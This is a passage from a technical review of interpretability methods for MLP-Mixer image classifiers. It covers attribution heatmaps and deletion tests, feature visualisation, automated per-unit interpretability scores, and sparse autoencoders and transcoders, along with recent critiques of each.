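FullGrad+ was the best gradient method without corrections, but it did slightly worse than DecompX, which splits every vector inside the network into one part per input token and carries the parts forward layer by layer. Corrected Input × Gradient beat DecompX by 15 points with about as much compute as an ordinary gradient.

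Integrated Gradients was a poor use of computation here. It did slightly worse than plain Input × Gradient on the model's own predictions and slightly better on the true labels. On a large Vision Transformer, Mehri and colleagues also tried adding Integrated Gradients' path averaging to other methods. This lowered FullGrad+'s score from 45.1 to 42.1, while the LibraGrad correction raised it to 62.4.

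HiResCAM's results are the most interesting for the question of position. It was the only CAM method in the comparison that did not add up maps from several layers, and on the Mixer it was barely better than random even after correction. On seven Transformers, the same correction raised its average from 34.2 to 50.6, so faulty gradients don't seem to be its main problem on the Mixer. It may have done poorly because the tokens in the layer it used no longer matched their own patches, but the study did not test this.

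On all seven Transformers, corrected FullGrad+ beat corrected Input × Gradient by 8 to 24 points, but on the Mixer it lost by 4. The same explanation would fit this difference, because FullGrad+ adds in maps from late layers, whereas Input × Gradient uses only the first layer's input, where each token still comes from a single patch. On the Mixer, corrected FullGrad+ still matched the object outlines slightly better than corrected Input × Gradient, so its maps were more plausible despite being less faithful.

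The high score for corrected Input × Gradient also partly answers the objection that holding gates constant hides patches that act by opening or closing gates. The deletion test actually removes patches, so its results include those effects. If they dominated, a method that ignores them should rank patches badly, but this one ranked them well.

The team that proposed the correction got these results on one Mixer and one dataset, so a replication by another group with a different fill would be useful.

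### What the Transformer results say about attention

Mehri and colleagues ran the same deletion test on seven Transformers. GenAtt, TokenTM and AttCAT are hybrids that combine attention weights with gradients.

| Method, average over Transformers | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.4 | – |
| Attention rollout | 31.3 | – |
| Raw attention | 42.6 | – |
| Input × Gradient | 30.7 | 45.1 |
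| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 |
| AttCAT (hybrid) | 43.4 | 63.5 |
| GenAtt (hybrid) | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| TokenTM (hybrid) | 49.8 | 51.7 |

The Mixer's score of 77.0, compared with 64.2 for the Transformers, does not show that Mixers are easier to explain. Random deletion already scored 42.0 on the Mixer and 25.4 on the Transformers, so the Mixer lost its predictions sooner whichever patches were removed first. The removal method also differed, because Mehri and colleagues dropped tokens entirely, which a Mixer does not allow.

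Adjusting for the random score doesn't show whether gradient methods work better on the Mixer or the Transformers, because two equally justified adjustments give opposite answers. The best method beat random by 35.0 points on the Mixer and 38.8 on the Transformers, but those margins are 60% of the distance between random and a perfect 100 on the Mixer and 52% on the Transformers.

Model size also matters. On the tiny version of the Vision Transformer, random deletion scored 40.5, close to the Mixer's 42.0, and corrected FullGrad+ scored 81.7. This comparison is fairer than the one with the average, and it provides no evidence that the Mixer is easier to explain. However, the two models differ in size and in how the test removed patches.

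Comparisons among the Transformers are safer. Rollout, GenAtt, TokenTM and raw attention have no result for SigLIP, a Transformer without a class token, so their averages cover six models. Leaving SigLIP out of the other methods' averages changes them little, with FullGrad+ averaging 40.1 and its corrected version 62.6.

With uncorrected gradients, Transformer users could find the important patches better by using attention. GenAtt and TokenTM beat FullGrad+ by 8 to 9 points, and even raw attention scored slightly higher. None of these three attention methods works on a Mixer, so its lack of attention weights was a practical disadvantage at that stage.

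The correction removed most of that advantage. Corrected FullGrad+, which does not need attention weights as a separate input, beat the corrected versions of GenAtt and TokenTM by more than 12 points. The hybrids seem to have led mainly because attention weights made up for faulty gradients. Mehri and colleagues conclude that specialised architectures may not need specialised attribution methods.

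Using attention still has some advantages. Corrected AttCAT came within a point of corrected FullGrad+ on average, and beat it on SigLIP by 77.4 to 73.5. The hybrids also matched object outlines better on some models. On the base-sized Vision Transformer, for example, corrected GenAtt scored 77.5 and corrected FullGrad+ scored 65.5. Even a corrected gradient passes back through a Transformer's attention weights, so they still affect the result without being displayed. But the comparison is evidence against the idea that a user must be able to extract those weights to get a good heatmap.

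### Heatmaps in medical use

A convincing but wrong heatmap could do harm in areas such as medical imaging. In *Token Mixing for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), Ahmed and Nandi adapted four pretrained Mixers to mammograms and tested them on three public datasets. The models with 16-pixel patches did best, and the Mixers ran 30–50% faster than leading convolutional networks such as ResNet and DenseNet. Ahmed and Nandi consider the Mixers well suited to real-time medical imaging, mainly for their accuracy, sensitivity and speed.

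None of those measurements can show whether a model relied on the lesion or on something else that correlated with the diagnosis, such as a mark left by one hospital's scanner. A Grad-CAM map might help, but a bright spot over the lesion doesn't show that the map is right. The classifier could have used the scanner mark while the map, which is taken from a late layer, wrongly highlighted the lesion. A basic check would be a deletion test, which compares the effect of removing the highlighted regions with the effect of removing random ones.

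Patch size also limits what such a map can show. At the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, a map of the final tokens has 196 cells for a Mixer with 16-pixel patches but only 49 (7 by 7) for one with 32-pixel patches, and a small lesion may fill only part of one of those 49 cells. Input × Gradient can score single pixels, but one would have to test that finer map separately.

A medical team also can't assume that the LibraGrad correction will help as much as it did on ImageNet. On bone X-rays, with a base-sized Vision Transformer, the correction worsened Input × Gradient's deletion score from 25.5 to 21.6, although Mehri and colleagues describe the improvement as universal. Random deletion scored 15.1. The correction raised FullGrad+'s score on the same X-rays from 32.8 to 43.2. On the ImageNet Mixer, however, corrected Input × Gradient did better than corrected FullGrad+, so a team explaining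 a Mixer trained on mammograms would have to test both on its own images.

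## What do individual units in a Mixer respond to?

Researchers know much less about a Mixer's individual units than about which patches matter to its predictions. The two main ways to study a unit are to synthesise an image that excites it as strongly as possible and to collect the real photographs that excite it most. The main study to synthesise images from Mixers did so only for their category scores, not for the units inside the network. A survey of those inner units using real photographs suggests that photographs explain most of them fairly well, but barely explain a group of units in ResMLP and in one Mixer variant.

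It isn't always clear what counts as one unit in a Mixer. In Mixer-B/16, a hidden unit in a channel-mixing MLP produces 196 numbers per image, one for each patch. One can average them, as researchers usually do for a channel of a convolutional network, or look for the patch with the highest value. A hidden unit in a token-mixing MLP produces 768 numbers per image, one for each channel. The plots by Tolstikhin and colleagues show the spatial pattern of such a unit's weights, but the content that activates it depends on the channel. Suppose a unit adds up the left half of the image and subtracts the right half. It responds to grass on the left in a channel with high values for grass, and to fur on the left in a channel with high values for fur. The unit may therefore have no single feature that it detects across all channels.

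### Searching for the image a unit responds to most

Feature visualisation keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image. It starts from random noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the unit's activation a:

$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(\mathbf{x})}{\partial \mathbf{x}},$$

where η sets the size of the step. If a = 3x₁ − 2x₂ and the search starts at (0, 0) with η = 0.1, the first step leads to (0.3, −0.2) and the activation rises from 0 to 1.3. In a real network the search may stop at a local maximum, with stronger images elsewhere. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the technique applies to any network whose gradients we can compute, which includes Mixers. Applying the same search to a category's score is called class inversion.

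The basic search rarely gives a readable picture. According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), it often produces fine, high-frequency patterns like those in adversarial examples, images altered to fool a classifier. Researchers therefore add penalties that push the search towards natural-looking images. DeepDream, a method from 2015, penalises large pixel values and sharp changes between neighbouring pixels.

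DeepInversion adds a third penalty, which uses batch normalisation. A network with batch normalisation stores the average and variance of each channel's values over its training images. DeepInversion compares these with the mean μₖ and variance σₖ² that the synthetic images produce in layer k:

$$R_{\text{feat}} = \sum_k \lVert \mu_k(\mathbf{x}) - \hat{\mu}_k \rVert + \lVert \sigma_k^2(\mathbf{x}) - \hat{\sigma}_k^2 \rVert,$$

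where the hats mark the stored values. A Mixer's LayerNorm stores no such values, so the penalty has nothing to compare with. ResMLP, as Touvron and colleagues designed it, has no batch normalisation either.

Anyone who has some real images can estimate the missing statistics by running those images through the network. *Dreaming to Distill* (2019), which introduced DeepInversion, tested this on CIFAR-10. A new network reached 90.52% accuracy when trained on synthetic images made with estimates from 100 real images, compared with 90.68% when the synthetic images were made with the stored statistics. *InvCoSS* (2025) does something similar for Transformers trained on medical images, with one pass over the whole training set. The same approach should work on a Mixer, but it doesn't help someone who has only the model.

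The penalties also need weights, and a good setting for one network can give noise or blur on another.

### Plug-In Inversion, step by step

In *Plug-In Inversion*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) replaced the penalties with random changes to the image during the search. As far as they knew, their method was the first to perform class inversion successfully on Vision Transformers and large MLP-based models. It combines four main techniques with jitter, an older technique that shifts the image slightly at random before each step.

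Centering starts the search with a small square and later adds a border of random noise around it. Without centering, pieces of the object tend to scatter towards the edges of the image.

Zoom starts at low resolution and enlarges the picture as the search proceeds, so the overall shape forms before the texture.

The method alternates between enlarging the image and padding it with noise over seven stages. For a final image of 224 by 224 pixels, it starts with 28 by 28 pixels of noise. The first stage enlarges this to 42 by 42 and pads it to 56 by 56. The second enlarges the result to 70 by 70 and pads it to 84 by 84, and the last enlarges to 210 by 210 and pads to 224 by 224. Each stage takes 400 steps after padding, for a total of 2,800.

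ColorShift rescales and shifts each of the three colour channels by random amounts:

$$\text{ColorShift}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\mathbf{x} - \mu.$$

Here μ lies between −1 and 1, and σ between about 0.37 and 2.72. With σ = 2 and μ = 0.3, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.7, and the next draw of σ and μ gives a different value. The search therefore can't raise the score by finding a single combination of colours that works. Ghiasi and colleagues conjecture that this forces it to find meaningful shapes. In their tests on a ResNet-50, ColorShift made the result insensitive to the weight of the smoothness penalty, and the search worked even without the penalty.

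Ensembling makes up to 32 copies of the current image, applies a different ColorShift to each, and averages the loss over them before each step. More copies gave slightly better pictures, but one or two were enough for satisfactory results.

Ghiasi and colleagues chose all the method's settings using an ordinary ResNet-50, then applied it without changing them to dozens of networks, including Mixer-B/16, Mixer-L/16 and several sizes of ResMLP. For the category "volcano", they report that the method produced an image with distinguishable, well-placed content for every network, although quality varied and they judged the images by eye.

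### Do other networks recognise the images?

A numerical test used both Plug-In Inversion and DeepDream to synthesise one image for each ImageNet category from two networks, ViT-B/32 (a base-sized Vision Transformer with 32-pixel patches) and ResMLP-36. A range of other classifiers then labelled the images. The Inception score in the table is higher when a standard classifier labels each image confidently and the whole set covers many labels.

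| Source of the images | Method | Correct label | Correct label in top five | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Plug-In Inversion | 77.0% | 89.5% | 28.17 |
| ViT-B/32 | DeepDream | 35.2% | 49.6% | 2.72 |
| ResMLP-36 | Plug-In Inversion | 49.2% | 62.0% | 6.79 |
| ResMLP-36 | DeepDream | 51.3% | 61.3% | 3.27 |

Plug-In Inversion did much better than DeepDream on the Transformer. On ResMLP, Plug-In Inversion had a better Inception score, but classifiers recognised the two methods' images about equally well on average. Most classifiers did better on the Plug-In Inversion images, but a few did much better on the DeepDream images.

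Random guessing among 1,000 categories would be right 0.1% of the time, so a rate of about 50% is good evidence that ResMLP's category scores depend partly on visual features that other classifiers also use. The result is weak evidence that ResMLP learned less recognisable features than the Transformer, because the two networks differ in more than how they mix patches, and the search settings came from a convolutional network, which may resemble one of them more than the other. The test also didn't include an MLP-Mixer, so the pictures are the only evidence for that model.

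Recognition by other networks is still a useful check, because the source network's own classifications are uninformative here. ViT-B/32 classified all of its own DeepDream images correctly, but the classifiers averaged only 35.2% on them, so the images contained little that other networks could recognize.

None of these results concern hidden units. A second study, *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022), visualised neurons inside many kinds of Transformer and found that neurons in models trained with captions respond to concepts more than to visual features. The variants it lists are all Transformers, and none is a Mixer. The method is disputed even for Transformers. Researchers who later compared units across models declined to use it because one step seemed hard to justify.

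### Real photographs as explanations

The alternative, which requires no search, is to run a large set of photographs through the network once, record each unit's activation, and display the photographs that produced the highest values for each unit. These pictures are always natural, but they contain many things. If a unit's top photographs all show dogs on grass, the unit may respond to the dogs or to the grass.

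One unit can also respond to several kinds of image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, describe a "grocery store" unit that has to respond to both rows of produce and shopfronts. They synthesised a separate image for each type, because a single synthetic image may show only one. A varied set of photographs would show both without this extra step.

Marking where in the photograph the response occurs helps people interpret it. For Transformers, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that people understood a feature significantly better when they saw the most active patch and category as well as the whole image. One could do the same for a Mixer's channel-mixing units, though in deep layers the most active position may hold information from elsewhere in the image. A token-mixing unit has no single most active patch.

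Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how much such pictures help people. Participants saw nine images that strongly excite a unit and nine that do the opposite, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models, none of them a Mixer. With real photographs as the explanation, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Synthetic images helped less for every model. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014. Accuracy fell sharply when the two photographs to compare were less extreme.

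### A score that replaces the participants

Testing people cost at least $12,000 for those nine models. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task with DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look to people. Call the photograph that excites the unit q₊ and the other q₋. For each, the method computes its average similarity to the nine exciting examples, minus its average similarity to the nine unexciting ones. If the results are Δ₊ and Δ₋, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

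$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)}},$$

where k is a constant that they fitted to people's answers on 5% of the tested units. Suppose q₊ has a similarity of 0.60 to the exciting examples and 0.30 to the others, and q₋ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ₊ = 0.30 and Δ₋ = −0.10. With k = 6, picked for illustration, p is 0.92. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such tasks for the same unit.

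The score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual units, where noise in the human answers would have limited even a perfect score to about 0.82. In a stronger test, Zimmermann and colleagues used units that had not yet been shown to people. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and recruited 236 new participants. The high-scoring units averaged 0.99 on the automatic score, the low-scoring ones averaged 0.63 and 0.59 in the two models, and people's accuracy came close to these predictions. The human data contain no Mixer units, so applying the score to Mixers assumes that it works equally well there. This seems reasonable, because the score depends only on which photographs a unit selects.

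### Mixers in the survey of 835 models

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image classifiers. The models' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The survey included Mixer-B/16, Mixer-L/16, several versions of ResMLP, a small gMLP, and gMixer, which adds multiplicative gates to Mixer's MLPs. Their averages therefore fall within the same range as those of the convolutional networks and Transformers, so by this measure a Mixer's units can't be drastically harder to interpret than those of other networks.

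The averages don't show how much more unit scores varied in some models than in others. Scores varied most in ResMLP-36, ResMLP-24, gMixer-24 and ResMLP-12. In the most variable models, the scores formed two clusters, a larger one much like the scores of an ordinary network and a smaller one just above 0.5. For units in the smaller cluster, the top photographs were almost no help in predicting which new photograph would strongly activate the unit.

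The survey shows one very low-scoring unit from each of these four models, and three of the four are in layers that mix patches. Four examples are too few to show where most of the unreadable units are, but there are two reasons to expect them in token mixing. First, a token-mixing unit applies the same spatial pattern to every channel, as in the grass and fur example, so averaging its responses over channels would blend many unrelated kinds of content. Second, narrow layers tended to score lower than wide ones in the same network, and a Mixer's token-mixing MLPs are much narrower than its channel-mixing MLPs. Scoring each token-mixing unit separately for each channel would show whether averaging causes the low scores. Mixer-B/16 has about 295,000 of these unit-channel combinations per layer, which is feasible for an automatic score.

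A high score doesn't mean that a unit is useful to the network. The score measures how alike the photographs that activate a unit most strongly look, so a unit that responds to blue can score well whether or not the classifier relies on blue. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, its average score peaked at around 0.93 after the first of 100 passes through the training data, then fell as accuracy rose. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, such as ones for colour, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Across the survey, more accurate models also tended to have lower scores. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) found that versions of GoogLeNet that had lost most of their accuracy could still score high.

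### Can feature visualisations mislead?

The most serious objection to synthetic images comes from Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*. They built networks whose feature visualisations have nothing to do with how the units respond to photographs. Take one unit F that responds to feathers and another, D, that responds to donuts. Add a detector E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, and combine them as

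$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big),$$

with a very large k. For a photograph, the first term is zero and A equals F. During feature visualisation E is 0, the second term vanishes and A equals D. The new unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the visualisations of a whole layer of Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet) in this way, even with the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy went from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could in principle use such a circuit to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor. Nothing in the trick depends on convolution, and a GELU also shrinks large negative values to almost zero, so it should work in a Mixer.

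Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception-V1, since few people will encounter a rigged network. For each category, they visualised the output unit to produce a synthetic image, then compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs from the same category, and 0 means as similar as two from different categories. Similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only towards the end. In the early and middle layers, the activations for a synthetic cat were no closer to those for a real cat than to those for a pizza.

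Their third argument is mathematical. Feature visualisation finds the input where a function is largest, but knowing that input is little help in predicting the function's values elsewhere. Take f(x) = x and g(x) = x¹⁰ for x between 0 and 1. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualisations are identical. But at x = 0.7, f is 0.7 and g is about 0.03. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, knowing the extreme points doesn't guarantee that you can correctly predict even whether the function's value at a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

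The proof rules out a guarantee, but the method may still work on most of the units that training produces. Earlier experiments, reviewed by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, found that synthetic images help people predict how units respond to real photographs, though less than other photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the method is useful, but recommend it only for suggesting hypotheses, not confirming them, and always together with real images. Real images have limits too, because they also show only the extremes of a unit's response, and other researchers have found ways to manipulate them.

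Later work has followed both parts of this advice. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, guide the search with feature statistics from real images, which should make the network process the synthetic image more as it would a photograph. This resembles DeepInversion's penalty but takes its targets from real images, so it doesn't need batch normalisation. *Probing the Probes* synthesised images for directions that represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse", and compared them with the real images that best matched each direction. The two sets showed consistent patterns.

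No one has run a comparable check on the images Plug-In Inversion produces from Mixers, and the need is greater there because ColorShift deliberately gives the images unnatural colours. The Inception-V1 test would be easy to repeat on Mixer-B/16, by synthesising an image for each category and comparing its activations in all twelve layers with those of real photographs. If the similarity stayed near zero until the last layers, the images would reveal something about the classifier's final scores but very little about how the Mixer computes them from a photograph.

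## Can sparse dictionaries make a Mixer's activations readable?

Sparse dictionaries could probably make many of a Mixer's activations easier to read, but nobody appears to have published a test on MLP-Mixer, ResMLP or gMLP. The method describes each token as a sum of a few learned directions, ideally with each direction standing for one thing, such as fur or a wheel. Researchers have applied it to Vision Transformers with encouraging results. It needs only token vectors, which a Mixer also has. But several studies from 2026 found that a dictionary can do well on the usual tests without recovering the features the network uses.

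*Understanding MLP-Mixer as a Wide and Sparse MLP* (2023) rewrites the mixing layers as parts of a much wider MLP in which most weights are zero. The word "sparse" in the title refers to those weights, and their sparsity doesn't imply that a token is a sum of a few readable features.

### Why one unit can respond to unrelated things

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cellphones and rulers. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that spreads across several units.

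Suppose a layer has only two units but has to represent ears, wheels and water. It could use three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{ear} = (0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \text{wheel} = (0.5,\ -0.87), \qquad \text{water} = (-1,\ 0).$$

An ear of strength 2 produces the activations (1, 1.73), and a wheel of strength 2 produces (1, −1.73). The first unit has the value 1 in both cases, so the photographs that activate it most would include both ears and wheels. The two units together still distinguish an ear from a wheel.

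### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from a large collection of activations, without labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a longer list of feature strengths **z**, and its decoder rebuilds **x** from them:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_e\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_k z_k\,\mathbf{d}_k.$$

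The vectors **d**ₖ are the dictionary, and **b**ₑ and **c** are learned constants. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k,$$

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the second penalises using many features. A popular variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the K largest strengths.

Suppose the three directions above are both the dictionary and the rows of **W**ₑ, and both constants are zero. For the ear, (1, 1.73), the encoder computes 2 for ear, −1 for wheel and −1 for water. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving (2, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds (1, 1.73) exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2.

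If the same patch contains an ear and a wheel, each of strength 2, the activations add up to (2, 0). The encoder now gives (1, 1, 0), half the correct strengths, and the decoder returns (1, 0). The squared error is 1 and the loss is 1.2. The directions interfere when features occur together, so the method works best when few features are present at once.

### Where to attach one in a Mixer

The simplest place to train a sparse dictionary is on the table of tokens after a layer. In Mixer-B/16, each image provides 196 training examples of 768 numbers, so ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would provide about 250 million per layer. A dictionary eight times as wide as the token would have 6,144 features. For a new image, each feature has 196 strengths, one per patch, which form a 14-by-14 location map without any attention. As with other maps of deep layers, a bright cell may reflect content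 from a different patch.

Each direction in a dictionary for the hidden layer of a token-mixing MLP would correspond to a spatial pattern. The layer produces 384 numbers for each of the 768 channels, so one image provides 768 examples. Multiplying a dictionary direction by **W**₂ gives 196 numbers, which are the spatial pattern that the feature adds to a channel. The feature's strengths would show which channels the pattern was added to for a particular image.

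A transcoder may suit token mixing better, because it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a layer's activations. In a token-mixing MLP, each transcoder feature would have one 14-by-14 pattern of patches that it reads from and another that it writes to. This pair of patterns would be closer to an attention map than a location map is, although each layer would still have 768 channels to examine.

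*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders instead of ordinary sparse autoencoders, which don't cleanly show how one feature causes another. It trains one transcoder for each MLP and tracks the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's imitation. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on the token vectors of neighbouring layers learn very similar features, which wastes computation.

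*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". This objection matters for a Mixer because each of the 384 hidden units in a token-mixing MLP already has a reading pattern in **W**₁ and a writing pattern in **W**₂. A transcoder would be worth training only if its patterns were clearer than the hidden units' own.

We have to trace a feature back through the GELU to find which earlier features activated it. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) does this in a Transformer that plays Othello, by holding each hidden unit's gate constant. The effective mixing matrix also holds the gates constant, so the method should carry over to token mixing, but it too would miss effects that work through the gates.

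### Factorising the activations instead

Matrix factorisation finds a small set of concepts without training an autoencoder. We collect activations in a table **A**, with one row per image crop, and approximate it as

$$\mathbf{A} \approx \mathbf{U}\mathbf{V},$$

where each row of **V** is a concept's direction and **U** records how much of each concept every crop contains. *CRAFT* (2022) requires both tables to be non-negative, so concepts can only add up and never cancel. It shows which concepts the network found in an image and where, and uses Sobol indices to estimate how much each one affected the decision. If a concept turns out to mix several things, CRAFT can break it down further. In experiments with people, the concepts helped participants understand the model.

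Non-negative factorisation doesn't fit a Mixer's tokens, because they contain negative numbers. Vision Transformers' tokens do too, so *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) used a variant for them that allows negative numbers in the directions but not in the amounts. It used the non-negative version for ResNets, whose ReLUs remove negative values. The variant should also work on a Mixer's tokens. Non-negative factorisation might nearly work in a Mixer's hidden layers, since a GELU never outputs less than about −0.17.

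### Finding out whether a feature affected the answer

A location map shows where a feature is present, but the classifier may ignore it. After the last LayerNorm of a Mixer, we can see this exactly, because a category's score is linear in the final tokens. With a dictionary for those tokens and the category's weights **w**, the score is

$$s = b + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c} + \sum_k \bar{z}_k\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_k) + \mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{e}}.$$

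Here b is the classifier's constant, z̄ₖ is the feature's average strength over the patches, and **ē** is the average of what the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The map shows the strengths that go into z̄ₖ, but not **w** · **d**ₖ, which determines how they affect the score.

Suppose a fur feature covers most of a dog and has an average strength of 0.5. If **w** · **d**ₖ is 2 for both "dog" and "cat", the feature adds 1 to both scores and doesn't affect which is higher. A floppy-ear feature might cover only a few patches and average 0.1. If its values of **w** · **d**ₖ are 8 for "dog" and −2 for "cat", it adds 0.8 to the dog score and subtracts 0.2 from the cat score. The ear feature therefore raises "dog" by 1 relative to "cat", although its map would look much less impressive than the fur map.

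In earlier layers, we need an experiment to measure how much a prediction depends on a feature. We ablate the feature by subtracting its contribution, zₖ**d**ₖ, from every token, then rerun the rest of the network and measure how far the score falls. Subtracting only this contribution is safer than replacing each token with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which would also remove everything the autoencoder missed.

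Ablating a feature leaves the photograph intact, so there are no hidden patches to fill, but it can still produce tokens unlike any the network normally receives. One remedy is to set the feature to its median strength over a dataset instead of to zero. Testing every feature this way takes one run per feature, while a gradient estimates all the effects in one backward pass. On a Mixer, that gradient would probably need the LayerNorm correction.

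### Evidence from other vision models

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features* tested dictionaries on CLIP, a Transformer trained to match images with captions. It scored each unit by the similarity of the images that activate it. The best original unit in each of the five tested layers scored 0.01. When one type of autoencoder had no more features than the layer had units, its best feature in each layer scored between 0.57 and 0.73. These top scores show that a dictionary can find some very specific features, but they don't show that most of its features are that specific.

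When people compared two sets of images, their judgment of which was more focused matched the score in 79% of cases. The study also fixed single features at chosen values in every image token. This made LLaVA, a language model that receives CLIP's tokens, mention a concept or leave it out, which is good evidence that features can have a causal effect. Most of the study's dictionaries described the class token, which a Mixer lacks, but those for this experiment used tokens picked at random from each image.

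*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* is the better guide for Mixers, because it covers every layer and its method bypasses attention. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on a standard Vision Transformer, CLIP, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the autoencoders' features easier to interpret than units at every layer. Features were harder to interpret in the middle layers than in the early and late ones, partly because they represented things like the space between two objects.

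Some of their early features depended on the patch grid. One responded to an L-shaped corner only when the corner lined up with the grid, not when it was split across patches. A Mixer cuts up images in the same way, so it probably has similar features. Other features responded to particular rows, columns or patches, which the study attributes to the position information a Transformer adds to its tokens. A Mixer adds none, but its token-mixing weights are tied to positions, so it may develop such features too.

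The researchers then linked features in neighbouring layers, using gradients to choose a small set, called a circuit, that mattered for the predicted category. To test a circuit, they kept its features and set all others to their medians. If the score is 10 with all features, 2 with none and 8 with the circuit, the circuit preserves (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 75%, of the effect. The table gives averages over different circuit sizes.

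| Effect preserved (%) | Vision Transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Selected units, corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Selected features, ordinary gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Selected features, corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

Features preserved much more of the effect than units did, and LibraGrad, the correction that helped so much on Mixer-L, helped here too. The links between features were less convincing. Removing the selected features in one layer of the Vision Transformer reduced the selected features in later layers by 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. The researchers also averaged each feature over all patches to keep the circuits small, so a circuit shows which features led to an answer but not how information moved across the image.

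A dictionary may help little if a layer's units are already readable. Zimmermann and colleagues applied their automatic interpretability score to autoencoders for two convolutional networks. The units in a GoogLeNet layer already averaged 0.912, and autoencoders didn't clearly raise that. In a less readable ResNet-50 layer, autoencoders raised the average from 0.854 to as much as 0.922, reached with ten times as many features as units. ResMLP's cluster of barely readable units could improve the most, but if those units are in the token-mixing layers, a dictionary of token vectors wouldn't describe them directly.

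### What critics found in 2026

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right features, and rare features are the most likely to be missing.

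They also trained autoencoders for language models with part of each autoencoder frozen at random values or held close to them. These scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on automatic interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). These tests therefore don't distinguish a learned dictionary from a largely random one. The result doesn't show that trained features are meaningless, because the constrained autoencoders still learned their remaining parts.

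*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that autoencoders got broadly similar quality scores on untrained and trained language models. In an untrained Mixer, tokens for blue sky and green grass would already differ because the pixels do, so a dictionary could contain a clear "blue" feature even though the model had learned nothing.

The most relevant criticism for a Mixer comes from Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, because they trained dictionaries on patch tokens. They captioned each region of an image and used a language model to suggest what a feature represents, based on the captions and how strongly the feature activated. The model then used that description to predict the feature's activations in other images, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.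 The dictionaries explained 89–99% of the variance in the tokens, but their average scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43.

Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that poor captions could account for some of the low scores. Some of their autoencoders were also hardly sparse, with half of all features active at once. The sparsest of the three types, with under 1% of features active, had the best average score, about 0.35 across models and datasets. But it always scored worst on the image-similarity measure from the CLIP study, so which dictionary looks most readable can depend on the measure used.

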